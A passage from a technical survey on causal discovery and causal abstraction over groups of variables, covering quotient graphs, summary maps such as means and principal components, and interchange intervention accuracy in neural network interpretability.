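Parviainen and Kaski used simulation to estimate how common these failures are. They generated random acyclic graphs with 20 units, connecting each pair of units by an arrow with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.9. They drew 100 graphs for each probability, and partitioned each graph at random ten times for each group size from two to five. They then used the PC algorithm to look for an acyclic group graph with exactly the right independences. The algorithm read the independences directly off the unit graph, so there was no sampling error.

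Failures were likely in sparse graphs with small groups and unlikely in dense graphs. Wahl and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, since units in dense graphs have more connections inside their groups.

Dense graphs also succeed for a less encouraging reason. Two groups of five have 25 pairs of units between them, so even if each pair has an arrow with probability only 0.1, the chance that the groups have no edge is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent. For two groups of two, it is about 66 per cent. Large groups and dense graphs therefore tend to produce group graphs with an edge between nearly every pair of groups. A graph with every possible edge has no separations, and it is faithful simply because there are no independences to misrepresent.

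The test was also lenient, because it checked only whether some acyclic group graph fits the independences, and that graph need not be the quotient graph. As Parviainen and Kaski note, real graphs and groupings may not behave like random ones. Researchers choose groups for a reason, and pruning a network's graph makes it sparser, which matters because failures were common among sparse graphs.

### Turning edges into arrows

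Once the PC algorithm has found the edges, it looks for colliders. If W and Z are each joined to Y by an edge but not to each other, and the algorithm found them independent without conditioning on Y, it draws W → Y ← Z. This is correct for single variables in a faithful graph, because a chain or fork through Y would have made W and Z dependent. In the broken chain, however, the true group graph is W → Y → Z, so the algorithm reverses the second arrow. In the second failure, the same rule happens to give the right graph.

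*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) describes the same problem with variables that combine measurements from several times. X and Y are dependent, and so are Y and Z, but X and Z are not. The standard rules then produce an arrow that points backwards in time. In a feedforward network, the order of the layers would reveal such an arrow if each group came wholly before or after each of the others.

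A more cautious version, the conservative PC algorithm, checks every set that makes W and Z independent. If some of these sets contain Y and others do not, it marks the three groups as ambiguous and doesn't draw a collider. It would mark both the broken chain and the second failure this way. Wahl and colleagues show that the algorithm is correct for groups when the unit graph is Markov and faithful, the quotient graph is acyclic and the tests are perfect. They recommend methods of this kind, which rely only on adjacency faithfulness, unless there is a specific reason to believe that full faithfulness holds. However, the algorithm does not mark non-local violations.

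After orienting the colliders, the PC algorithm uses Meek's rules to direct the remaining edges. Parviainen and Kaski designed their earlier example with the groups S, T, U and V to test the first of these rules. S and T are independent, but conditioning on U makes them dependent through s₂ → u₂ ← t₁, so the algorithm draws S → U ← T. If the remaining edge, between U and V, pointed at U, then S → U ← V would be a collider, and S and V would be independent. They are dependent, so the rule draws U → V, although the true arrow runs from V to U.

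The rule goes wrong because it assumes the edge between S and U has only one direction. The collider test detected s₂ → u₂, but S and V are dependent because of v₁ → u₁ → s₁, which runs from U to S.

Wahl and colleagues blame the assumption that the group graph is acyclic, not the rules. The true quotient graph is cyclic and connects S and T, but S and T are independent in the data, so the graph isn't faithful. The PC algorithm is known to be correct when the true group graph is acyclic and faithful, and this example meets neither requirement.

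The two papers mean different things by faithfulness for groups. Parviainen and Kaski mean that some acyclic graph fits the independences exactly, which one can check from data. Wahl and colleagues mean that the true quotient graph fits them, and checking this requires knowing that graph. The reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't help someone who has only the independences, which don't reveal the cycles. *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) faces the same problem in biology. The discovery algorithm it uses needs a partition with an acyclic quotient graph and cannot test whether it has one, so the paper builds partitions from background knowledge about genes. In a feedforward network, the layers provide the necessary background knowledge.

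Arrows that come from colliders are safer. Parviainen and Kaski prove that if W and Z are independent given some other groups, and every conditioning set that includes Y makes them dependent, then W and Z are both group causes of Y. In their example, S and T do influence U, through u₂. The broken chain doesn't satisfy the second requirement, so checking that conditioning creates a dependence would prevent that mistake.

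Inferring the unit graph first and grouping afterwards can also avoid some of these problems. In Parviainen and Kaski's experiments with discrete data, this approach was more accurate than testing groups directly. Direct tests need a lot of data, because a group of five binary units has 32 possible states, and conditioning on two such groups divides the data into 1,024 cells.

Starting with units can also settle directions that group tests can't. Suppose Y₁ → Y₂ ← Y₃ inside group Y, and Y₂ → Z. The algorithm can use the collider at Y₂ to infer that the edge between Y₂ and Z points to Z, whereas a test between the two groups shows only that they are dependent. But as Wahl and colleagues point out, a single wrong test result for Y₁ and Y₃ can produce the same arrow when the arrow is wrong. Group tests don't compare Y₁ with Y₃, so this error can't arise with them.

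### Hidden common causes

So far, we have assumed that nothing outside the graph affects two groups at once. In practice, a researcher may have pruned or never recorded a feature that influences both. The usual algorithm for this is FCI, which extends PC to allow hidden common causes. In its output, an arrowhead pointing at W means that W does not cause the variable at the other end of the edge.

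Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Non-Markovian Systems* (2026), show that FCI can get causes and effects backwards when it runs on groups. Their example has eight units, but five are enough. Suppose a group W contains w₁, w₂ and w₃, where w₁ causes x and w₂ causes y. One hidden variable affects both x and w₃, and another affects both w₃ and y. The only path between x and y has a collider at w₃, so x and y are independent, but conditioning on W makes them dependent. FCI infers from this that W is a collider and puts arrowheads at W on both edges. These arrowheads mean that W causes neither x nor y, although it causes both.

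In a causal graph over single variables, the arrows determine both what causes what and which variables are independent. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that edges between groups are not enough to determine the independences, even when the group graph is acyclic. Anand and colleagues therefore record the two kinds of information separately. They use arrows for causes and an additional mark, called an independence arc, for the independences in each set of three groups where two outer groups both have an edge to a middle one.

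| Independence arc | Outer groups before conditioning on the middle group | After conditioning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally connecting | Dependent | Independent | Ordinary chain or fork |
| Conditionally connecting | Independent | Dependent | Ordinary collider |
| Never connecting | Independent | Independent | Broken chain |
| Always connecting | Dependent | Dependent | One middle unit causes both outer groups, and another shares a hidden cause with each |

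The first three arcs come from earlier work that assumed no hidden common causes. The fourth is new, because two groups without an edge between them can be dependent both before and after conditioning only if there are hidden causes.

The second failure, W → Y₁ ← Y₂ ← Z, also gets a never-connecting arc. The arrows in the grouped graph still form a collider at Y, but the arc indicates that W and Z stay independent given Y. If Y₁ also has an arrow to a unit in another group D, then conditioning on D but not Y makes W and Z dependent, because it opens the collider at Y₁ without blocking the path at Y₂. A "connection mark" naming D records this exception.

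Arcs over three groups can't represent a non-local violation alone, so the notation also includes "separation marks". When V → W → Y → Z contains two separate chains, the arc over V, W and Y and the arc over W, Y and Z are both marginally connecting. The first gets a mark naming Z and the second a mark naming V. Together, the marks show that the two connections don't join up.

LC-CLOC, the algorithm that infers these graphs from data, can't determine the direction of any edge if every group has more than one unit. It needs some groups with a single unit, where finding a collider still has its usual meaning, and can then use those to determine the direction of other edges.

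Anand and colleagues compared LC-CLOC with running FCI on all the units and grouping afterwards, using random graphs with 3 to 15 groups. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the groups had one unit, and the rest had between 2 and 16. LC-CLOC needed orders of magnitude fewer independence tests, but FCI recovered more of the graph. FCI's advantage grew with the number of groups and shrank as the share of single-unit groups rose.

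The order of the layers in a feedforward network often determines the edge directions. If researchers also have an accurate unit graph, they can read the arcs and marks from it without running independence tests. Adding these to the drawing would let a reader distinguish a broken chain from a working one.

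## Reducing a group to one number

The theorems so far use the value of every member of a group, and *From Local to Cluster* (2026) does the same by treating each group as a vector. Interpretability researchers usually reduce a group to a single value, such as the mean or sum of 50 features, their projection onto one direction, or a label like "Texas" that is either on or off. The function that computes this value from the members' values is called a summary map.

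Reducing a group to one number makes independence tests much easier, and sometimes loses nothing that matters. Wahl and colleagues describe the best case for a mean, in which each member is a shared signal plus its own noise, and only the signal affects other groups. With 100 members and independent noise, averaging divides the noise variance by 100, so the mean almost equals the signal. Means become unreliable when the members do different things.

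### Members that push in opposite directions

Suppose a group Y has two independent members, Y₁ and Y₂, each with variance 1, and a later unit computes Z = Y₁ − Y₂. The covariance between the group's mean and Z is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, although the group determines Z completely. Raising both members by 1 raises the mean by 1 but leaves Z unchanged, so this intervention doesn't reveal the influence either. A graph drawn from the means would lack the edge from Y to Z.

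The covariance is zero only because the two members vary equally. If Y₁ had variance 4, the covariance would be 1.5, and a higher mean would go with a higher Z. If Y₂ had variance 4 instead, the covariance would be −1.5. Two researchers who study the same network on different prompts could therefore disagree about whether the group excites or suppresses Z.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe a similar case from medicine in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets meant to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. A diet can raise the total by raising either LDL cholesterol, which increases the risk of heart disease, or HDL cholesterol, which lowers it according to the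 consensus the paper cites.

Later evidence complicates this account, because HDL cholesterol may itself be a summary of things with different effects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mendelian randomization study of the role of lipoprotein subfractions*, used genetic differences between people as a natural experiment to estimate effects on coronary artery disease. The estimate was 0.38 for LDL cholesterol but only −0.053 for HDL cholesterol (95 per cent interval −0.13 to 0.03). When they added the concentration of medium-sized HDL particles to the analysis, those particles had an estimated protective effect of −0.69, and the estimate for HDL cholesterol changed to a harmful 0.30.

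### What it means to change a total

In the example with Z = Y₁ − Y₂, one can raise the mean by 1 by raising either Y₁ or Y₂ by 2. The first change raises Z by 2, and the second lowers it by 2. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) makes the same point about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is by definition the sum of its components, so changing it requires changing at least one of them, and one has to specify which. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention that doesn't specify this ambiguous.

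The ambiguity remains even in randomised experiments. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that comparing different totals can mix mismatched comparisons of their parts, even when there is no selection into treatment. For example, if (Y₁, Y₂) goes from (2, 0) to (1, 2), the mean rises from 1 to 1.5 while Y₁ falls, and Z drops from 2 to −1.

Even the direction of an arrow can be ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses the same arrows as Parviainen and Kaski's four-variable example, with X₁ affecting Y₁ and Y₂ affecting X₂, and averages the two Xs and the two Ys. Changing the X average through X₁ moves the Y average, but changing it through X₂ does not. Changing the Y average through Y₂ moves the X average. The paper concludes that the causal direction depends on which actions are available as well as on the system.

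*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but an arrow between them in either direction gives an invalid model of the interventions the paper considers. The paper suggests that perhaps no causal graph over the two variables is adequate.

### A common cause that the mean only partly records

Summaries can also create edges. Wahl and colleagues give a model with a group W that has two members and affects two other variables:

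Y = W₁ + 2W₂ + noise

Z = W₁ + 2W₂ + noise

W₁, W₂ and the two noise terms are all independent of one another. Y and Z don't influence each other, and they are independent given both W₁ and W₂, because only the separate noise terms of Y and Z can still vary.

Now condition on the mean m = (W₁ + W₂)/2 instead. The part that Y and Z share can be split as

W₁ + 2W₂ = 3m + (W₂ − W₁)/2.

Fixing m removes the first term but not the second, which is uncorrelated with m. If all four sources of variation have variance 1, the second term has variance 1/2. Given m, Y and Z each have variance 3/2 and their covariance is 1/2, so their partial correlation is 1/3. An algorithm that tests the means would keep a spurious edge between Y and Z.

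The mean is a reasonable approximation here, accounting for 90 per cent of the variance of W₁ + 2W₂. Conditioning on it lowers the correlation between Y and Z from 5/6 to 1/3. But an independence test only tests whether the remaining correlation is zero, and more data will make it more likely to reject independence. Less noise makes the problem worse. If the noise in Y and Z had variance 0.1, the partial correlation would be 0.83, so the problem may be severe in neural networks, whose units have no noise of their own.

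Replacing the mean with W₁ + 2W₂ removes the error, because that sum determines everything Y and Z have in common. Wahl and colleagues attribute the error to choosing the summary separately from the causal analysis. The right weights depend on how the group affects later variables, and one number may not be enough. If W₁ and W₂ are independent Gaussians and three later units combine them in three different proportions, holding a single weighted sum fixed cannot make all three units independent of each other.

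*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves that aggregating repeated samples of the same variables preserves conditional independence in linear systems. Every term in such a total has the same role in the equations. The proof doesn't cover this linear example, which adds W₁ and W₂, because they have different weights.

### Why the largest component may be the wrong one

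Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a group's activations vary most. Researchers often keep only the position along that direction, called the first principal component. This retains more of the group's variance than any other single direction would, but later units may depend on the variation it leaves out.

Suppose a group Y consists of two independent variables, Y₁ with variance 100 and Y₂ with variance 1, and that Z = 5Y₂. The first principal component of Y is Y₁, which has 99 per cent of the group's variance but no effect on Z, so replacing Y with this component removes the edge from Y to Z. It can also add a spurious edge. If another unit depends on Y₂, that unit and Z remain correlated after conditioning on the first component, and an edge can appear between them. Wahl and colleagues mention a possible case in climate science, where the part of El Niño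 that affects the North Atlantic may not be its dominant component.

In a neural network, the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose Y₂ is a hidden unit that outputs max(0, input). Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 20 and dividing its outgoing weights by 20 leaves the network's output unchanged. But Y₂ now has variance 400, so it becomes the first principal component. Two networks that compute the same function and differ only in the scale of their units can therefore have group graphs with different edges.

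### Same summary, same effects

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a condition, abstract invariance, that rules out the ambiguity. Two settings of the units with the same summaries must have the same effects on every group's summary, whatever values the noise takes. Most existing definitions of causal abstraction, which relate a detailed model to a simpler one, are well defined only if this condition holds.

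Both examples with means fail. The mean of Y₁ and Y₂ is 1 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0), but Z is 0 at the first and 2 at the second. The mean of W₁ and W₂ is also 1 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0), but Y is 3 plus noise at the first and 2 plus noise at the second. The weighted sum W₁ + 2W₂ passes. For example, it equals 3 at both (1, 1) and (3, 0), and Y and Z are 3 plus noise at both. The difference Y₁ − Y₂ passes in the first example for the same reason.

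Researchers can test whether the mean is an adequate summary of a group by raising one member and lowering another by the same amount, which keeps the mean fixed, then checking for changes downstream. Any change rules out the mean as a summary, but finding none doesn't confirm it, because other shifts that keep the mean fixed could still have an effect.

The mean can replace a group's members if every later unit adds them with equal weights, as in Z = max(0, Y₁ + Y₂). It can fail if the members first pass through separate thresholds. For example, Z = max(0, Y₁ − 1) + max(0, Y₂ − 1) is 0 at (1, 1) and 1 at (2, 0), although the mean is 1 at both points.

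The condition protects against spurious edges. When it holds, one can compute each group's summary from the summaries of its parent groups and the group's own noise. So if the quotient graph is acyclic and the noise is independent between groups, the summaries have the Markov property for that graph.

The abstract invariance condition doesn't protect against missing edges. Ninad and colleagues give an example in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* in which the summary cancels an influence on a group. In the simplest case, a variable x affects two members equally, so that each is x plus noise, and the summary is the difference between them, which removes x. If the group affects no other variable, the condition holds, but the graph over summaries has no edge from x to the group.

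One can also build a summary to satisfy the condition. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states with the same effects into classes and uses the class as the high-level variable. For Z = Y₁ − Y₂, each class contains all the pairs (Y₁, Y₂) with the same difference. But if another unit computes Y₁ + Y₂, the sum and difference together determine Y₁ and Y₂, so each pair has its own class and the summary is no simpler than the original pair.

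### Working with a summary that loses information

Xia and Bareinboim point out that dimension reduction often violates their condition, and that researchers can rarely verify it without the true model. They therefore extend causal abstraction to summaries that violate the condition.

Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. "Give the customer a cheap plan" is then ambiguous, because the chance of approval is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2.

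They resolve this by treating the instruction as a random choice between the cheap plans, in the proportions each company normally sells them. Company 1 sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so a cheap plan from it is approved with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Company 2 has the opposite proportions, which gives 0.26.

The company affects approval only through the plan, so the graph company → plan → approval is correct for the actual plans, but it is wrong for the labels, because approval still depends on the company when the label is fixed at "cheap". Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow from company to approval. For each group whose summary fails the condition, they add arrows from the group's parents to its children and double-headed arrows between its children. Double-headed arrows stand for hidden common causes. Further rules cover hidden common causes already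 in the graph. In the model with W₁ and W₂, using the mean adds a double-headed arrow between Y and Z, which accounts for the partial correlation of 1/3.

They prove that the enlarged graph describes all the constraints on the summaries. Its new arrows are needed for correct predictions about the labels, but they are spurious if read as parts of the mechanism. When the actual plan is held fixed, the company has no influence on approval.

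One experiment tested the extra arrows on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit affects the image, the image affects a colour label, and the summary records only whether the image is light or dark. A model restricted to the ordinary cluster graph, which lacks the extra arrows, could not learn the correct answer. With the enlarged graph, the model's error fell as the sample grew and was lower than that of a model that used the full images.

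Defining an intervention by the usual mix of members has drawbacks. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which "setting" a total means selecting the cases where it already has that value. If the components and the outcome share a cause, the total appears to affect the outcome even when no component does. Xia and Bareinboim avoid this by setting the members themselves, so members that have no effect will show none. But the size of an effect still depends on the mix. In a neural network, a different set of prompts can change the mix, and therefore the effect of raising a group's mean, even though the weights stay the same.

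### Checking summaries against whole groups

Ninad and colleagues want to know which groups affect each other, which is a weaker goal than building a causal model over the summaries. They use the summaries only to make the independence tests easier. Total cholesterol is acceptable for this purpose if one draws conclusions about the pair (LDL, HDL) and not about the total.

They call a summary map valid if the summaries have exactly the same independences as the full groups. With an invalid map, an algorithm can miss an edge because the summaries are independent where the groups are dependent, as with Z = Y₁ − Y₂. It can also add an edge because the summaries are dependent where the groups are independent, as with W₁ and W₂.

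Checking every independence in the full groups would make the summaries pointless, so Ninad and colleagues run the PC algorithm on the summaries and recheck only some of its findings. Their independence score is the share of the independences found by the algorithm that also hold between the full groups. For Z = Y₁ − Y₂, the algorithm finds that the group's mean is independent of Z, but the test on the full group finds a dependence, so the score is 0.

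A dependence score does the same for dependences. There are usually too many to recheck them all, so the practical version rechecks only the dependence with the strongest statistical evidence for each edge.

This shortcut misses the spurious edge in the W₁ and W₂ example, which Ninad and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. The strongest evidence for an edge between Y and Z is their correlation of 5/6 before conditioning on anything. That correlation is real, so the recheck confirms it. The mistake appears only after conditioning on the mean, and the practical score does not recheck that test. The algorithm also finds no independences among the three summaries, so the independence score is 1 by convention. Both scores are therefore perfect for a graph with a false edge. The full dependence score would detect the false edge, and Ninad and colleagues' proof that a perfect joint score guarantees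 a valid summary assumes this full version.

The independence score detected cancellation well. In simulations, Ninad and colleagues drew connection strengths from a range that they shifted from entirely positive to evenly balanced around zero. As the range became more balanced, PC on the averages found fewer of the true edges, and the independence score also fell. The score can be computed without knowing the true graph. Using first principal components also did worse overall than using full groups, and a growing share of the resulting edges were false as the connections between groups became denser.

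Their method, Adag (not the ADAG tool for grouping features mentioned earlier), uses these scores to decide how much of each group to keep. It starts with a small summary, such as one principal component per group, and adds components until the score reaches a chosen target. This gave better graphs than testing the full groups when samples were small. With large samples, the full groups did better when the target was 0.7, but raising it to 0.9 let Adag recover more of the true edges.

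They also tested Adag on simulated climate data with three regions of 49 grid points each and 200 time steps. Of the edges found using full groups, 66 per cent were real, compared with 85 per cent using Adag. Both approaches found nearly all of the real edges, 98 per cent with full groups and 97 per cent with Adag. The simulator generates the grid values from a smaller number of underlying climate patterns, which favours principal components. A group of features chosen because their labels look alike may not have such a pattern behind it.

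## Causal abstraction: agreement under intervention

Independence tests compare summaries using recorded activations. In a neural network, we can test the high-level model more directly by changing the activations in a group and checking whether the model predicts what the network does next. If it does for every intervention under consideration, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

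Rubenstein and colleagues set out the idea in 2017, in the paper with the cholesterol example. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave it a stricter definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and three co-authors applied it to neural networks in 2021. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) reworked the theory for systems that compute without noise and showed that many interpretability methods are special cases of it.

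### Two maps that have to agree

The state map, τ, takes the values of all the units and returns the values of the high-level variables. The intervention map, ω, takes a change to the network and returns the matching change to the high-level model. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(the result of running L under i) = the result of running H under ω(i).

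Intervening on the network and then summarising must give the same result as intervening on the high-level model. The intervention map must also preserve order, so if one intervention fixes everything that another fixes and more, its translation must fix everything that the other's translation fixes. Definitions differ on whether every high-level state needs a counterpart in the network. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the 2017 definition did not require this, but Beckers and Halpern showed that an abstraction should.

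If a model has random inputs, the equation compares probability distributions instead of single runs. Beckers and Halpern found that an unfortunate choice of distributions can then hide a difference between the mechanisms, as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) describe in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*.

For example, let X and U be independent fair coins, and let the low-level model set Y to 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The high-level model keeps X but sets Y by an independent fair coin flip. Whether X is left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, Y is a fair coin in both models and is independent of X. The high-level model is therefore an exact transformation, even though it lacks the arrow from X to Y.

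Beckers and Halpern introduced uniform transformations to exclude such cases. A transformation is uniform if, for every distribution of the outside influences on the low-level model, some distribution for the high-level model makes the transformation exact. Suppose U is 1 with probability 0.9. Then Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is set to 0, and with probability 0.1 when X is set to 1. The high-level Y does not depend on X, so no high-level distribution can match both probabilities, and the transformation is not uniform.

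Researchers who compare single runs of a neural network avoid this problem, because flipping X while U stays fixed always flips Y. The problem returns if they average over runs. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y in half of them and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect of patching X is zero.

### Building an abstraction from groups

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation built from a partition of the units. Each high-level variable has its own group of units and its own summary map. Another group holds the units that the high-level model leaves out. Together, the summary maps form the state map and determine which interventions on groups count as interventions on high-level variables.

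Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues divide the construction into three steps: leave out some units, merge the rest into groups, and merge the values of each group. Each group keeps all its members' values until the last step. Merging units into groups can create cycles, as with any quotient graph.

The last step needs the most care, as one of their examples shows. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, using

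y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂,

and the output z = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2. They leave out y₃, which gives x₁ and x₂ direct arrows to z. They then group y₁ with y₂ and reduce the pair to one bit, which is 1 if x₁ is at least x₂. The high-level model outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0.

This model gives the right output for every input, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but an interchange intervention contradicts that claim. On the input 3, 1, the pair (y₁, y₂) is (2, 0). If we patch in the pair (0, 2) from the input 1, 3, the network outputs (0 + 2 + 4)/2 = 3. In the high-level model, the bit changes to 0, so the output is x₂ = 1. The network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, but the bit records only which is larger, so the summary fails the abstract invariance condition.

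A causal model with only two variables, an input that causes an output, can reproduce the behaviour of any network. Agreement on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside a network.

### One network worked through

The thirteen-unit network introduced earlier does have a correct abstraction, because Geiger and colleagues chose its weights to match the logic circuit with gates B₁, B₂ and C. On binary inputs, the network should report whether the comparison of x₁ with x₂ gives the same result as the comparison of x₃ with x₄. As before, the first hidden layer is

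h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Call the units of the second hidden layer k₁ to k₄:

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

k₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). (The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but they must be negative. Otherwise y would be 1.98 when both pairs are unequal, and the network would give the wrong answer.)

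| High-level variable | Group of units | Summary map |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, one each | The value itself |
| B₁ | h₁, h₂ | 1 if h₁ = h₂, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | h₃, h₄ | 1 if h₃ = h₄, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |
| None | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | Left out |

We use 0, 0, 1, 0 as the base input and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source input. To test B₁, we run the network on the base input but set h₁ and h₂ to the values they have on the source input.

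| | Base input | Source input | Base input with h₁ and h₂ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C according to the network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B₁, B₂ in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C according to the circuit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit correctly predicts the patched output, which is 1 even though both ordinary runs give 0. This makes the test fairly demanding, because a circuit that only repeated the base output or copied the source output would fail.

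We can check all the other interchange interventions at once. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. Then y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). On binary inputs, a is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it isn't, and b does the same for the second pair, even if the two come from different inputs. If a = b, then y is 0 and C is 1. If a and b differ, y is 0.01 and C is 0. The circuit has the same rule, so the two always agree. (The argument covers only activations that some input produces. Forcing h₁ and h₂ both to 1 would break the agreement.)

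Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues verified a larger version by computer. Each of its four positions can hold one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

Researchers don't have to write the summary maps for hidden groups by hand. They can label each pattern of activations with the value that the high-level variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same pattern but require different labels, the abstraction fails. If the labels are consistent, the variable has the right value on every ordinary run by construction, so only patched runs can test the abstraction further.

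### What a score of 90 per cent leaves open

Trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = E[1{out(τ(Lᵢ)) = out(H_ω(i))}], with i drawn from P.

Lᵢ is the result of running the network under intervention i, H_ω(i) is the result of running the high-level model under the matching intervention, and "out" selects the output. The term in braces is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, so IIA is the proportion of tests in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. P is the distribution from which the researcher draws the tests.

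A group of units with no influence on the output can still have an IIA of 90 per cent. In the circuit, patching B₁ flips the output only when the base and source inputs have different values of B₁. If these values differ in just 10 per cent of the tests, the group scores 90 per cent, because the output should stay the same in the rest. If the base and source are drawn independently from all sixteen binary inputs, the values differ half the time and the group scores 50 per cent. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out.

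A high-level model can also score well despite a missing edge. Suppose x₃ and x₄ are equal in 90 per cent of the base inputs, so that B₂ is usually 1. C then equals B₁ in 90 per cent of cases. If the tests patch only B₁, a model in which C copies B₁, with no arrow from B₂, scores 90 per cent.

An average doesn't show where the failures are, either. They could be scattered at random or include every input of one kind. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) uses a worst-case measure instead. Its abstraction error is the largest discrepancy over all choices of which high-level variables to change and which to observe. This measure would reveal the missing arrow from B₂, but one rare failure can make a useful model score as badly as a useless one.

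### Arrows that disappear in the summary

The arrows in a quotient graph come from the units, whereas those in a high-level model come from its own equations. Schooltink and Zennaro showed that the two graphs have exactly the same arrows if the high-level model predicts all interventions correctly and every summary map is one-to-one, meaning that it relabels a group's values without merging any. Anand and colleagues had already shown the converse, that every acyclic quotient graph has such a model.

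Their results assume statistical faithfulness, and the coin example shows why that assumption is necessary. In that example, the maps merge no values and the distributions agree under every intervention, but the high-level model still lacks the arrow from X to Y.

Most useful summary maps merge values, which can remove arrows. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, X is 1 or 2, Z is an odd number, and Y = X × Z. The high-level model keeps X and Z but records only whether Y is odd or even. Y is odd whenever X is 1 and even whenever X is 2, so the high-level model needs no arrow from Z to Y. It predicts every intervention correctly, even though, when X is 1, changing Z from 3 to 5 changes Y from 3 to 5. Anyone who takes the node to mean Y itself, rather than whether Y is odd or even, will wrongly think that Z has no influence on Y.

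*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) gives the general rule that agreement between the models' predictions guarantees agreement between their graphs only if the abstraction preserves all causal dependencies.

Losing an arrow can also improve a graph. In the earlier broken chain W → Y → Z, Y₁ = max(0, w), Y₂ = max(0, x) and Z = 2Y₂. If we summarise the group Y by Y₂ alone, the high-level equations become Y = max(0, x) and Z = 2Y. They correctly predict the effect of every intervention, and the graph loses the arrow from W to Y and the spurious path from W to Z. Keeping both Y₁ and Y₂ would be just as accurate but would also keep the path.

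Merging the values of a cause is riskier than merging those of an effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. If the summary map merges the two values of X but keeps those of Y, the arrow from X to Y disappears from the high-level model. This time the model also stops working, because its value for X no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

### Graphs with units left out

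Schooltink and Zennaro define a partial cluster DAG for high-level models that leave out some units, since an ordinary quotient graph puts every unit in a group. The partial cluster DAG has an arrow from one group to another if a directed path runs from a member of the first to a member of the second with only left-out units, if any, in between. It also has a double-headed arrow between two groups if a left-out unit influences both through such paths.

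In their example, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. Leaving tar out of the graph adds an arrow from each cause to each outcome. It also adds a double-headed arrow between the outcomes, because people with the same smoking habits and the same exposure to air pollution can still have different amounts of tar.

In a neural network, a left-out unit has no such variation of its own. If all its inputs are in the graph with their full values, they determine the unit's value, and the double-headed arrow is unnecessary. The arrow may be needed if the inputs are left out too, or if a summary map has discarded part of their values. In the thirteen-unit network, each left-out unit affects only the output, so the partial cluster DAG is the graph of the circuit.

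### Wrong arrows that pass the tests

Schooltink and Zennaro also prove that merging values can't create an arrow. If a high-level model predicts all interventions correctly, each of its arrows corresponds to a real influence, either direct or through units the model leaves out. But this holds only if the model and the network agree on every intervention on the high-level variables, and experiments usually test only some of them.

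Suppose two internal units A and B both copy the input X, which is a fair coin flip, and the output copies A. A researcher proposes a model in which the output copies B instead. If every test patches A and B together from the same source input, the network and the proposed model both output that source's X. The model scores 100 per cent even though it has a spurious arrow from B to the output and lacks the real arrow from A.

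Patching A alone distinguishes the two models. The network's output then follows the source, but the wrong model predicts no change, so it is wrong half the time. If only 10 per cent of the tests patch A alone and the rest patch both units, the wrong model still scores 95 per cent. A high score supports a particular arrow only if the tests include cases where a model without that arrow would make a different prediction.

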